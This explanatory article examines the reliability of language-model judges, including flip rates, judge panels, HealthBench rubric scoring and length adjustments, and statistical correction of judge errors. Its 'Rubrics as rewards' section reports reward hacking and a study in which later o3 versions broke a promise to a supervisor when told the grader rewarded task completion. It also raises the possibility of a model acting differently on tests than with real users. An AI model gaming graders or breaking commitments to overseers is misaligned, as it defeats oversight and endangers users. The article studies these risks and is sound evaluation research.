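The test was also harsher than ordinary use. Yagubyan chose closely matched responses, which received average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. The trials presented the responses in random order, so some flips may reflect position bias.

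In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) kept the order fixed and asked whether such flips change a leaderboard. Four judges compared ten models' answers with a fixed baseline on AlpacaEval and on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena. They also scored answers on MT-Bench. Each judge ran every evaluation ten times at temperature 0.

Ayyagari's flip rate is the share of pairs of runs with different verdicts, which gives higher numbers than Yagubyan's measure. If nine runs favor one response and one favors the other, Yagubyan's measure gives 10%, while Ayyagari's gives 20% because 9 of the 45 pairs differ. On Arena-Hard, Ayyagari's flip rate was 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 4.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Server software may have reused some earlier responses, in which case the true rates are higher. Ayyagari didn't test why verdicts change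 at temperature 0, but suspects tiny rounding differences that depend on which other requests the server is processing at the same time.

These flips hardly affected the ranking that Gemini 2.5 Pro produced. Its top one, top three and top five models were the same in all ten runs. The two Claude Sonnet judges changed their top three or top five in about half of the comparisons between runs.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) reports more consistent judging. Claude Opus 4.8 read 774 records of agents that hadn't examined all the files they were supposed to, and decided whether each agent had admitted this, left it out or claimed otherwise. It judged every record eight times and gave the same verdict each time for 91.1% of them. A single verdict matched the majority verdict for that record 97.7% of the time. A judge is probably more consistent when it answers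 a specific question about a report than when it chooses between two good essays.

### Replacing the judge

Developers retire old models, so an evaluator who tracks scores over several years will eventually have to change judges. If scores rise afterward, the tested model may have improved, or the new judge may give higher scores to answers of the same quality.

Ayyagari compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its successor, Sonnet 4.6, on the same answers. On Arena-Hard, the two judges ranked about 5 of the 45 pairs of models in opposite orders. Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Sonnet judges disagreed on 18% to 29% of the pairs, though some of that disagreement may have arisen because the study cut off long answers at 2,048 tokens. Average MT-Bench scores differed by about 2 points out of 10 depending on the judge. A developer who changes judges should therefore regrade the old answers before comparing them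 with new ones.

A newer judge isn't necessarily more accurate. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax M2 on four datasets. Going from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters raised Qwen3's accuracy on LLMBar, a set of deliberately misleading response pairs, from 46.3% to 61.7%. Of the 18 comparisons between consecutive sizes or releases, only this one and the same size comparison on Chatbot Arena votes showed a statistically significant difference after correction for multiple tests.

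None of the MiniMax updates changed accuracy by more than 2.2 points. The releases may still not be interchangeable, because two judges with the same accuracy can be wrong about different responses. No judge was best on all four datasets.

### Panels of judges

If one judge is unreliable, an obvious remedy is to let several vote. This works well when their errors are independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven developers on questions that 100 people had answered. Most questions asked whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli measured the correlation between each pair of judges' errors and used a formula from survey statistics to estimate how many independent votes the panel was worth:

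effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation. On the main dataset φ was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.2, independent votes. With that correlation, a panel of any size would be equivalent to at most about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case.

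| Dataset | Panel's majority vote | Best single judge | Prediction for independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (sentence pairs) | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI (sentence pairs) | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI (choice of explanation) | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The comparison with the best single judge is a little unfair to the panel, because an evaluator knows which judge is best only after seeing the right answers. Kohli also deliberately included many questions on which people disagreed, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings of an ambiguous sentence. But the panel was worth only 2.0 votes on RewardBench too, so ambiguity in the sentence datasets can't be the whole explanation.

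Using models from different developers reduced the correlation between judges' errors only slightly, from about 0.44 within a family to 0.39 between families. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456.

A panel can still outperform all of its members. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product data for online shops, the panel did so even though its 21 judge configurations were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes by the same formula. A majority vote counts weak and strong judges equally, so whether a panel beats its best member depends partly on how much better that member is than the rest. In the same study, judges from the same family had much more similar errors (0.53) than judges from different families (0.34), which suggests that adding a judge from a new family is more useful than adding another prompt.

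The least independent panel is a single judge asked several times. Yang and colleagues found error correlations of at least 0.94 between repeated LLMBar verdicts from the same Qwen3 model. For the smallest model, accuracy was 46.3% with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five.

### Preferences that go in circles

Pairwise verdicts can also contradict each other. A judge may prefer summary A to B, B to C, and C to A, so no ranking fits all three. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, looked for such cycles in four judges' comparisons of eight summaries for each of 30 news articles.

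When the judges compared the summaries' coherence, 0.8% to 4.1% of triples formed a cycle, but 33% to 50% of articles had at least one. For one judge on fluency, the share of articles reached 67%. Eight summaries form 56 triples, and one cycle is enough for an article to count, so many articles can have a cycle even when few triples do. A judge that chose at random would produce about 14 cycles per article. The highest count was 17, from Mistral Small 3.1 on one article, where its verdicts were no more consistent than random choices.

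Cycles are most likely when the summaries are about equally good, so they are partly a sign that there is no clear winner. Gupta and Kumar tried ranking methods that remove the cycles by reversing as few verdicts as possible. These didn't consistently match human rankings better than counting wins. Cycles are therefore more useful for finding articles that need a human reader than for improving the rankings.

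Scoring summaries one at a time avoids cycles, but the marks can be unreliable. The researchers also had the judges give marks from 1 to 5 and calculated how wide a range around each mark had to be to include the human mark at least 90% of the time. The range covered about three of the five possible marks for relevance and nearly all five for fluency, which made the judges' fluency marks almost useless. Nearly all the summaries were fluent, so the judges had little to distinguish.

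### RAND's Judge Reliability Harness

An evaluator can run many of these checks with a free tool from the research institute RAND, described in *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026). The tool takes responses with known labels, makes altered copies and checks whether a judge labels each copy correctly. Changes to layout, wording or length should not affect the label, but a rewrite that reverses the meaning should change it. People can review the altered copies before the test.

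They tried it on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. PERSUADE contains school essays marked from 1 to 6, while HarmBench and FORTRESS ask whether a response is harmful. These are the average shares of expected labels across the four judges:

| Change to the response | PERSUADE | HarmBench | FORTRESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 68% | 83% |
| Layout (average of three tests) | 43% | 56% | 78% |
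| Paraphrase | 60% | 72% | 58% |
| Longer version | 43% | 77% | 65% |
| Meaning reversed | Not tested | 63% | 50% |

Dev and colleagues conclude that changes in formatting affect judges more than changes in wording. This holds for HarmBench but not for FORTRESS when the results are compared with those for the unchanged copies in the top row. On PERSUADE, the judges did slightly better after the layout changes than with no change. Their low scores there probably come from disagreement with the original marks, which would count as a failure on every test. Each test used only about ten responses per benchmark, so these results are more useful as a demonstration of the tool than as a ranking of judges.

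The harness can also alter records of agents at work. In 16 records with a planted violation of the rubric, Claude Opus 4.5 missed 31% of the violations, while GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick each missed 12.5%. Gemini also wrongly flagged 25% of the records that had been edited to comply. Llama was the cheapest judge and tied with GPT-4o for the best overall accuracy, but 32 records are too few to show that it is generally as good.

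### Do judges still prefer longer answers?

Norman and colleagues found almost no verbosity bias. They measured it as the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict, which was below 0.011 for all 21 judges on MT-Bench. Yang and colleagues added a harmless but useless passage to responses from LLMBar. Their measure of verbosity bias was 0.547 for the smallest Qwen3 model and about 0.13 for the MiniMax models. One of these, MiniMax M2.7, was also in the audit, where its correlation was 0.0004.

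Padding changes a response's length but not its useful content, so a change of verdict is evidence of bias. A correlation between length and verdict across ordinary responses also reflects quality. A fair judge will often choose longer answers if they tend to be better, and a biased judge could show almost no correlation if longer answers tend to be worse.

The audit's correlations are also suspiciously small. With 2,391 pairs, chance alone would typically produce correlations of around 0.02 between length and verdict. The judges saw the same responses, so their results aren't independent, but it is still odd that none of the 21 reached even 0.011. One possible cause is an error in combining the two response orders. Until someone checks this, the padding test is better evidence, and it suggests that stronger judges have less verbosity bias but still have some.

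Chen and colleagues, who tested judges on overstated scientific claims, also found that the answer keys can be partly predicted from surface features of the responses. Predictors that used only features such as length and formatting matched 67.4% of MT-Bench's human votes, so a judge could agree with people fairly often without assessing the content. RewardBench's designers tried to prevent this by limiting the length of the preferred responses, but they overcorrected, and choosing the shorter response now gives the right answer on 59.7% of its pairs.

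## HealthBench: grading by written criteria

The judges in the last two sections mostly decided which of two responses was better. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, replaces that broad question with many narrow ones. For each conversation, physicians wrote a rubric, which is a list of criteria for what a good reply should and shouldn't contain, with points for each. The judge decides only whether the reply meets each criterion.

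OpenAI and 262 physicians from 60 countries created 5,000 conversations in 49 languages for HealthBench, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. Each ends with a user's message that the model has to answer. The rubrics for grading the answers contain 48,562 criteria, about ten per conversation. One variant, HealthBench Hard, has 1,000 difficult conversations. Another, HealthBench Consensus, uses only criteria that at least two physicians validated. OpenAI says in *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) that over 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness every week.

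### Grading one reply

A criterion can add or subtract up to 10 points. Gumus (2026), in *EvidenceAgentBench*, a newer medical benchmark that adopts HealthBench's scoring, writes out the formula:

score = max(0, points of positive criteria met − points of penalties met) / points of all positive criteria

Suppose a parent writes that a three-year-old swallowed some iron tablets an hour ago but seems fine, and asks whether to make her vomit. A model replies:

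*Don't make her vomit. Call your poison center now and have the bottle with you. How many tablets did she take, and how strong are they? It's a good sign that she seems fine. While you wait, you can give her activated charcoal, which soaks up the iron.*

An invented rubric for this conversation might look like this:

| Criterion | Points | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the parent to call a poison center or emergency services now | +10 | Yes |
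| Says not to make the child vomit | +7 | Yes |
| Explains that a child can seem well for hours after an iron overdose | +6 | No |
| Asks how many tablets she took and how strong they were | +5 | Yes |
| Treats the lack of symptoms as reassuring | −6 | Yes |
| Suggests waiting for symptoms before getting help | −9 | No |

The reply earns 10 + 7 + 5 − 6 = 16 of 28 possible points, or 57%.

The reply's last sentence is false, because charcoal binds very little iron. But no criterion mentions charcoal, so it would score 57% with or without that advice.

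Gumus applies the floor of zero to every answer, but HealthBench probably applies it only to the final average. In OpenAI's 2025 results, GPT-4o scored 0.0% on HealthBench Hard. If the floor applied to each answer, GPT-4o would have had to score almost nothing on all 1,000 conversations to get that result. A floor for each answer also means that dangerous advice scores no lower than useless advice.

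### What the criteria catch

Splitting up the judgment moves much of the medical knowledge from the judge to the rubric. The judge only has to check whether a reply mentions, for example, that a poisoned child can look healthy. It grades one response at a time, so position bias between responses can't arise, and nobody has to decide what a 7 out of 10 means. Developers can also see whether a model lost points on emergencies or on failing to ask questions.

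Specific criteria require a physician to foresee the mistakes. A general criterion such as "contains no false medical statements" would cover the charcoal mistake, but the judge would then need to know about charcoal, and the rubric was meant to make that knowledge unnecessary.

When points are added up, several small merits can also offset a serious mistake. In the example, asking about the tablets nearly makes up for the false reassurance. Larger penalties help. In Gumus's rubrics for summaries of medical evidence, a made-up citation loses 6 points, while getting both the direction and the size of a treatment's effect right earns 5. Averaging over conversations also hides failures. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey, notes that worst-case performance on HealthBench was a third lower and that emergencies were among the weak areas.

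The wording of a criterion can also cause a judge to grade incorrectly. Gumus sent every criterion to the judge with an empty answer, which should meet none of them. On 14 of 30 questions, the judge marked the penalty for refusing to help as met, apparently because it treated the empty answer as a refusal. After Gumus reworded the penalty, the judge marked none of the 745 criteria as met. Any rubric's author could run this test with little effort.

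A single criterion that judges apply inconsistently can still change a ranking. In Gumus's main test, a second judge agreed with the first on 94% of the decisions. Most of the disagreement was over one penalty, for citing an irrelevant source, and that was enough to reorder the models.

### How well physicians agree

HealthBench's original judge is GPT-4.1. To check it, OpenAI had physicians decide whether responses met the consensus criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzes the resulting 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians. They cover 29,511 pairs of one response and one criterion, nearly all of which received just two verdicts.

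The judge's macro F1, the average of its F1 scores for "met" and "not met", was 0.709. Physicians marked 77% of criteria as met, so a judge that always answered "met" would have an F1 of 0.87 for "met", 0 for "not met", and a macro F1 of 0.44.

Agreement ranged from 55% to 75% both between physicians and between the judge and physicians. The data also allow a rough estimate of the F1 that a physician would get. About 22% of pairs of verdicts disagreed. If one physician's verdicts serve as the answer key for another's, both would say "met" in about 66% of cases and "not met" in 12%. The two F1 scores are then 0.86 and 0.52, and the macro F1 is 0.69. So GPT-4.1 did about as well as a typical physician. (This is only approximate, since OpenAI may have combined the criteria differently.)

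That is less impressive than it sounds, because physicians don't agree with each other very well. With 77% of criteria met, two people marking criteria as met at random at that rate would agree 65% of the time. The physicians' 78% agreement is therefore only about 0.38 on Scott's π, the chance-corrected measure from the MMLU section.

As on MT-Bench, disagreement among human graders limits how well any judge can score. Even a judge that matched every unanimous verdict would agree with individual physicians only 89% of the time and have a macro F1 of about 0.85. GPT-4.1 could still improve, but no judge could reach an F1 near 1 with these labels.

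Differences between physicians, such as some being stricter than others, explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and differences between criteria explained 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% came from the particular case and chance. Borgohain and Mariathas found that missing context or ambiguous phrasing raised the odds of disagreement about 2.5 times, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference.

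Benchmark designers could therefore reduce disagreement a little by filling in missing details, which explain only about 3% of it. However, HealthBench deliberately leaves details out of some conversations to test whether the model asks for them, and filling them in would remove that test. Physicians disagreed most about criteria of this kind, in 30% of cases.

### HealthBench Professional

In April 2026, OpenAI released a second benchmark, which covers questions that clinicians ask at work. OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), a review for medical staff, describes how physicians reduced 15,079 candidate conversations to 525 tasks. Nearly half are about diagnosis and treatment, 27% about writing and documentation, and 15% about medical research. At least three physicians reviewed each task. The judge is GPT-5.4, a more capable model than the judge in the original HealthBench.

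HealthBench's tasks are deliberately hard. In about a third of them, physicians were trying to make the model fail, and OpenAI overrepresented difficult conversations by a factor of 3.5. A score of 60 therefore doesn't mean that 40% of a model's everyday answers are bad.

OpenAI also had specialists answer the tasks with web access and unlimited time, but without AI. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* gives these scores:

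| Source of the answers | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
| Physicians | 43.7 |

The physicians' score of 43.7 is probably not a good measure of their competence. Their weakest area was writing and documentation, where they scored 32.1 against 64.1 for ChatGPT for Clinicians. The rubrics probably reward a completeness that busy doctors don't aim for, since it seems unlikely that specialists with unlimited time wrote notes half as good as a chatbot's. The gap was much smaller on diagnosis and treatment, 42.7 to 51.0, and there was no significant difference on difficult cases from ordinary use.

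### The price of 500 characters

A longer reply has more chances to meet a positive criterion. OpenAI therefore adjusts scores for length. On HealthBench Professional, a reply loses 1.47 points for every 500 characters above 2,000. GPT-6 Astra scored 68.2 with an average of 3,185 characters:

68.2 − 1.47 × (3,185 − 2,000) / 500 = 68.2 − 3.5 = 64.7

Replies under 2,000 characters gain points at the same rate. The original HealthBench has a higher rate, 2.99 points per 500 characters. OpenAI lists these results in Astra's system card:

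| Model | Professional: raw | Characters | Adjusted | HealthBench: raw | Characters | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57.2 | 3,818 | 51.8 | 58.4 | 2,313 | 56.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 59.8 | 3,389 | 55.7 | 55.4 | 1,930 | 55.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 62.4 | 3,618 | 57.7 | 58.7 | 2,285 | 57.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.1 | 3,228 | 60.5 | 55.6 | 1,764 | 57.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 68.2 | 3,185 | 64.7 | 56.9 | 1,760 | 58.3 |

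Astra leads on HealthBench Professional with or without the adjustment. On the original test, it ranks third by raw score and first only after the adjustment, so that lead depends on the adjustment rate OpenAI chose.

The length penalty rate for HealthBench Professional is reasonable on average. OpenMFM reports that raising GPT-5.4's verbosity setting from low to medium added about 1,300 characters and 3.9 raw points. The penalty for 1,300 characters is 3.8 points, which cancels almost all of the gain. Another model may gain more or less from the same number of characters. AlpacaEval's length control estimates the effect of length separately for each model, but a fixed rate is harder to manipulate. Dubois and colleagues showed that a developer can exploit the per-model estimates.

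However, the length penalty applies equally to padding and useful detail. In the iron example, explaining that a child can seem well for hours would earn 6 of 28 points, raising the score by 21 percentage points. At HealthBench's rate, a 500-character paragraph lowers it by about 3. A model therefore gains on average by adding any paragraph of that length with more than a one-in-seven chance of meeting a criterion like that, even if most such paragraphs are useless to the parent. A paragraph that the parent needs but that no physician included in the rubric always lowers the score.

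Taken literally, the bonus for short replies would also give an empty reply 15.7 points on HealthBench Hard, where the rate is 3.92. Astra's adjusted score there is 36.6.

### A noise ceiling and a correction

OpenAI believes that the original HealthBench "is approaching a noise ceiling for frontier models", meaning that the remaining differences in score mostly reflect flaws in the test. It recommends HealthBench Professional instead, because gains there have better predicted gains on its other, unpublished tests. The adjusted scores in the table fit this view, since the five models are within 2.5 points of each other on the original test but spread over 12.9 points on the newer one.

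A ceiling of around 58 out of 100 seems low, but it's possible if many criteria reflect one physician's preferences. If doctors disagree on a fifth of verdicts, some criteria will reward things that other doctors would leave out. But OpenAI doesn't give a number for the ceiling, and its 2025 results complicate the claim. That year's chart has gpt-5-thinking at 67.2 on the same conversations, well above any raw score in the table. The chart doesn't give the length of the replies, so gpt-5-thinking may have scored higher just by writing more.

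Differences of a point or two are also reliable only if the test was run properly. On September 22, 2026, 19 days after publishing the card, OpenAI revised Astra's HealthBench scores to correct a "misconfiguration". The notice doesn't describe the fault or repeat the old scores, so readers can't tell whether the correction was larger than Astra's 1.3-point lead over GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Whose opinion counts

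*GAPS* (2025), which proposes a rival benchmark, objects that HealthBench's physicians wrote and weighted the criteria without explaining why one matters more than another, and without tying them to medical guidelines or the strength of the evidence. GAPS generates its rubrics from medical guidelines instead.

Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, argue that guidelines aren't good enough either. They want medical AI to be trained and tested on what happened to real patients after treatment. A rubric based on expert opinion can't show that a model's answers are better than the experts', and a model would lose points for correctly departing from current practice. This is a fair objection to using HealthBench as a measure of superhuman medicine. It matters less for the parent with the iron tablets, where the experts are right and the rubric only needs to check whether the model gives their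 advice.

Shah, who works on Stanford's MedHELM tests of medical AI, was more positive. In Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, Shah called physician-written criteria "a very good way to do such evaluations".

Another problem, according to The Decoder, is that OpenAI tested its own models on its own benchmark. OpenAI points out that its models also rank at the top of independent tests, including MedHELM, and that anyone can download the data. OpenMFM adds that OpenAI judged the difficulty of the tasks by its own models' performance. This probably made the benchmark harder for OpenAI's models than for their rivals.

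OpenAI's models also do the judging, so self-preference is a concern. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had 12 models grade each other. They began with programming problems and simple instructions such as "no commas", where a program can check every criterion. For each judge, they took criteria that a response had failed and compared how often the judge wrongly passed its own responses with how often it wrongly passed those of unrelated models.

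On the programming problems, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to pass its own failures. Overall, 97% of its verdicts were correct, so such mistakes were rare, but the result shows that a clear criterion doesn't prevent self-preference. On the simple instructions, the bias was weaker when judges used rubrics than when they compared two responses.

HealthBench's criteria have no certain answers, so Pombal and colleagues used the majority vote of five judges as the reference. After allowing for each judge's general strictness, GPT-5 gave its own answers 4.6 points too many, and the small model Gemma 3 4B gave its own 10.9 too many. Since a majority of judges can be wrong, part of GPT-5's excess may have been deserved. Some judges, including both Llama models, were less likely to overrate their own answers than other models' answers. Penalties were more prone to bias in favor of a judge's own answers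 than positive criteria were.

The official judges, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4, were not among the 12. If GPT-5.4 had a bias as large as GPT-5's, that bias would more than account for GPT-5.4's 1.1-point lead over Claude Opus 4.7 on HealthBench Professional, but not for the 12-point lead of ChatGPT for Clinicians. Panels of judges, covered in the previous section, reduced the bias but didn't remove it.

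### Rubrics as rewards

Developers can use a rubric to train a model as well as to test it. In reinforcement learning, the model writes many responses, a grader scores them, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. A program can grade mathematics or code. A rubric and a judge extend the method to medical advice, which such a program cannot grade.

Physicians' rubrics take a lot of expert time, however. HealthBench took 262 physicians 11 months. *Health-SCORE* (2026) instead uses general criteria that apply to many conversations, which two experts checked over several weeks. One criterion requires a response to follow "the latest clinical guidelines related to the condition". This approach takes much less expert time, but it loses the main advantage of a specific rubric because the judge has to know the guidelines.

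Gaps in a rubric do more damage when it is used for training than when it is used for testing. A false claim about charcoal doesn't lower the score, so training doesn't discourage it. If confident extra advice sometimes meets a criterion, training will encourage more of it, whether or not it is true. Pombal and colleagues also expect self-preference to speed up reward hacking, in which a model learns to raise its score without doing the task better, but they didn't test this.

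A model might also learn a more general strategy of working out what the grader rewards and providing it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in OpenAI's o3. The team, from OpenAI and the safety group Apollo Research, used versions saved at different stages of a training run that had no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents described an automatic grader that rewards finishing a task at any cost and an OpenAI leadership that wants honesty, while the other's described a grader that rewards honesty and a leadership that wants the task finished at any cost.

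Both copies then got a coding task in which the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and is tempted to use it to finish the work. The table shows how often they broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards finishing | Told that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 points to 78. The late version could be very honest, but mostly when it believed the grader wanted honesty. A second test, on falsifying reports, had a similar result.

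The researchers also gave the grader and other authorities opposite preferences about harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader. The increase was clear on two of the four main tests, and results were mixed on the other two.

The grader in these documents checks code, so the study doesn't show that training on rubrics has the same effect. It seems likely enough, since a model is rewarded for satisfying the grader whatever the grader checks. If so, rubric scores become harder to trust. A model could recognize a HealthBench conversation as a test, write what a physician's rubric would probably contain, and be less careful with a real parent.

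### Perfect on every criterion

Harvey, a company that makes AI for lawyers, uses much longer rubrics in its Legal Agent Benchmark. In one task, an agent reads the contracts of a software company being sold for $458 million and writes a memo on the risks. LawNext's *Some thoughts on Harvey's launch of LAB* (2026) reports that the rubric for this task has 57 criteria and that the memo gets credit only if it passes all of them.

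This rule stops small merits from making up for a serious mistake, but it also magnifies the judge's errors. If a judge had an independent 1% chance of wrongly rejecting each criterion, a flawless memo would pass all 57 only 0.99^57 = 56% of the time.

Passing every criterion still doesn't rule out an invented contract clause that no criterion mentions. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, an independent version with 120 private tasks, therefore adds a separate check of the finished work against the source documents. A hallucination is material if it would mislead a reader on a substantive point, and a single one reduces the score for the task to zero. Three judges from different companies grade each criterion, and the final score averages their results. These are three of the models on the leaderboard:

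| Model | Criteria passed | Material hallucinations per task | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 | 94.4% | 0.03 | 20.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | 93.8% | 0.06 | 15.0% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 96.0% | 1.68 | 8.9% |

Muse Spark 1.3, from Meta, passed more criteria than any other model in the top 15, but its work contained more than one material hallucination per task on average. It would rank first on criteria alone, but it ranks tenth with the extra check for hallucinations.

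This check wouldn't work unchanged for HealthBench, because a parent's question comes without source documents. A checker would have to find its own evidence, as HalluHard's judge does, and its mistakes would add errors to the score.

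## Feedback on 366 student programs: correcting for a judge's errors

A judge's mistakes matter less if an evaluator can measure them and remove their effect from the score. Epidemiologists have long done this with imperfect medical tests, and the same methods work, within limits, for language-model judges.

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), a study largely from the National University of Singapore, shows how large a judge's errors can be. In the study, 14 models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, and the same models then judged all the feedback. In one exercise, a student has to swap the values of x and y and writes "x, y = x, y", which changes nothing. There are many good ways to explain that mistake, so there is no reference answer for the feedback. The judge sees the exercise, the student's program, the test results and a corrected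 program, and labels each comment valid or invalid.

Human experts labeled every comment from six of the models. Labeling the comments from five of them took about 200 hours, and the labels for the sixth, GPT-4, came from an earlier study. A comment was invalid if it made a wrong suggestion or referred to code that wasn't in the program. Redundant explanations and suggestions about style counted as valid.

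| Model that wrote the feedback | Valid | Invalid | Share valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 833 | 40 | 95.4% |
| GPT-4o | 953 | 66 | 93.5% |
| DeepSeek 2.5 | 974 | 72 | 93.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1,142 | 88 | 92.8% |
| Qwen Coder Plus | 830 | 64 | 92.8% |
| GPT-4 | 788 | 123 | 86.5% |
| All six | 5,520 | 453 | 92.4% |

A judge's sensitivity is the share of valid comments it accepts, and its specificity is the share of invalid comments it rejects. Most judges had a sensitivity above 96% and a specificity below 25%. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest specificity (53.5%) but the lowest sensitivity (83.8%). More than a quarter of the invalid comments were accepted by all 14 judges.

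Overall agreement hides this because so few comments are invalid. A judge with a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 25% would accept 5,299 of the valid comments in the table and reject 113 of the invalid ones. It would agree with the experts 90.6% of the time, though Cohen's kappa would be only about 0.24. A program that accepted every comment would agree with them more often, 92.4% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rates give an agreement of about 81%, so it would rank last of the three, although it rejects more than twice as many invalid comments as the first judge.

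### Votes and vetoes

Jain and colleagues wanted to estimate the share of a model's comments that are valid. Single judges usually overestimated this share, but the largest error was an underestimate of 17.6 percentage points (75.2% instead of 92.8%, for Qwen Coder Plus).

A majority vote, in which at least 8 of the 14 judges had to accept a comment, lowered the maximum error only to 14.8 points. The main problem was that 9.7% of the verdicts were missing or in the wrong format, and each of these counted against the comment. When the researchers recovered most of these verdicts, the maximum error fell to 4.8 points. A "minority veto", in which four rejections were enough to reject a comment, lowered it to 2.8 points. The researchers needed the human labels to find that four was the best threshold.

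The veto estimates the share of valid comments well, but it is not good at finding invalid ones. It accepted 95.5% of valid comments and rejected 30.9% of invalid ones. At those rates, it would wrongly reject about 248 of the comments in the table and wrongly accept about 313, and these errors nearly cancel out in the estimate. A teacher who used the veto to screen feedback would still give students about seven in ten of the invalid comments.

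The last remedy was a regression that estimates each model's share of valid comments together with each judge's sensitivity and specificity. It has 42 unknowns and 196 observations, one for each pairing of a model and a judge. With no human labels, its estimates were off by up to 15.8 points, because it treated the judges' lenient verdicts as accurate. With human labels for five models, its error on the sixth was 1.2 points.

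Jain and colleagues call this a twofold improvement on the best vote, but the regression helps by less than that comparison suggests. The 1.2 is an average over the six possible choices of the sixth model, while the veto's 2.8 is its worst result. The six models are also so similar that ignoring the judges and guessing the average of the other five for the sixth would be off by 2.3 points on average.

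### Solving for the true rate

The regression extends a formula that works for a single judge. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for medical screening, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language models.

Let θ be the true share of correct responses. The judge accepts some responses because they are correct and others by mistake:

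observed rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Grouping the terms that contain θ gives:

observed rate = θ × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

and therefore:

θ = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.96 and a specificity of 0.25 accepts 87.6% of a model's responses, the true rate of correct responses is (0.876 + 0.25 − 1) / (0.96 + 0.25 − 1) = 0.126 / 0.21, or 60%. In a set of 1,000 responses, 600 would then be correct. The judge would accept 576 of those and 300 of the 400 wrong ones, for a total of 876.

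This judge would accept 75% of the responses from a model that was always wrong and 96% from one that was always right, so the raw scores of all models would fall within a 21-point range. At a true rate of about 95%, the judge's two kinds of mistake cancel out and the raw score is correct. Most of the models in the Singapore study were close to that rate, which helps explain why simple methods did fairly well there. The same judge would overrate a model with a true rate of 60% by almost 28 points.

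The correction stretches those 21 points back to 100, and it stretches any error in the judge's estimated rates as well. These are the results for the same observed 87.6% and a sensitivity of 0.96:

| Assumed specificity | Corrected rate |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | 47.5% |
| 0.23 | 55.8% |
| 0.25 | 60.0% |
| 0.27 | 63.5% |
| 0.30 | 67.7% |

An evaluator has to estimate the specificity from responses that people have labeled. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate. If the judge has graded a very large number of responses, it is approximately:

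variance = [(1 − θ)² × spec × (1 − spec) / m0 + θ² × sens × (1 − sens) / m1] / (sens + spec − 1)²

Here m0 and m1 are the numbers of wrong and correct responses that people labeled. With 100 of each, the standard error in the example is 10 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 40% to 80%. Using a judge this lenient makes the estimate less precise than having people label 200 random responses without the judge, which would give an interval of about 53% to 67%.

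A stricter judge would make the estimate more precise. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the formula to GPT-5.4's judgments of whether two reviewers of a scientific paper had made similar points. On 164 labeled pairs, the model's sensitivity was 87.1% and its specificity 96.8%. With those rates, the same 200 labels would give a standard error of about 2.5 points, compared with 3.5 for human labels alone.

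### A judge that errs differently on each model

The GPT-5.4 correction assumes that the judge's error rates are the same across all 65,704 pairs it graded. The equivalent assumption when comparing models is that the judge's error rates are the same for each model, which can easily be false. One model's wrong answers may be more fluent than another's, or closer to the answers the judge would give.

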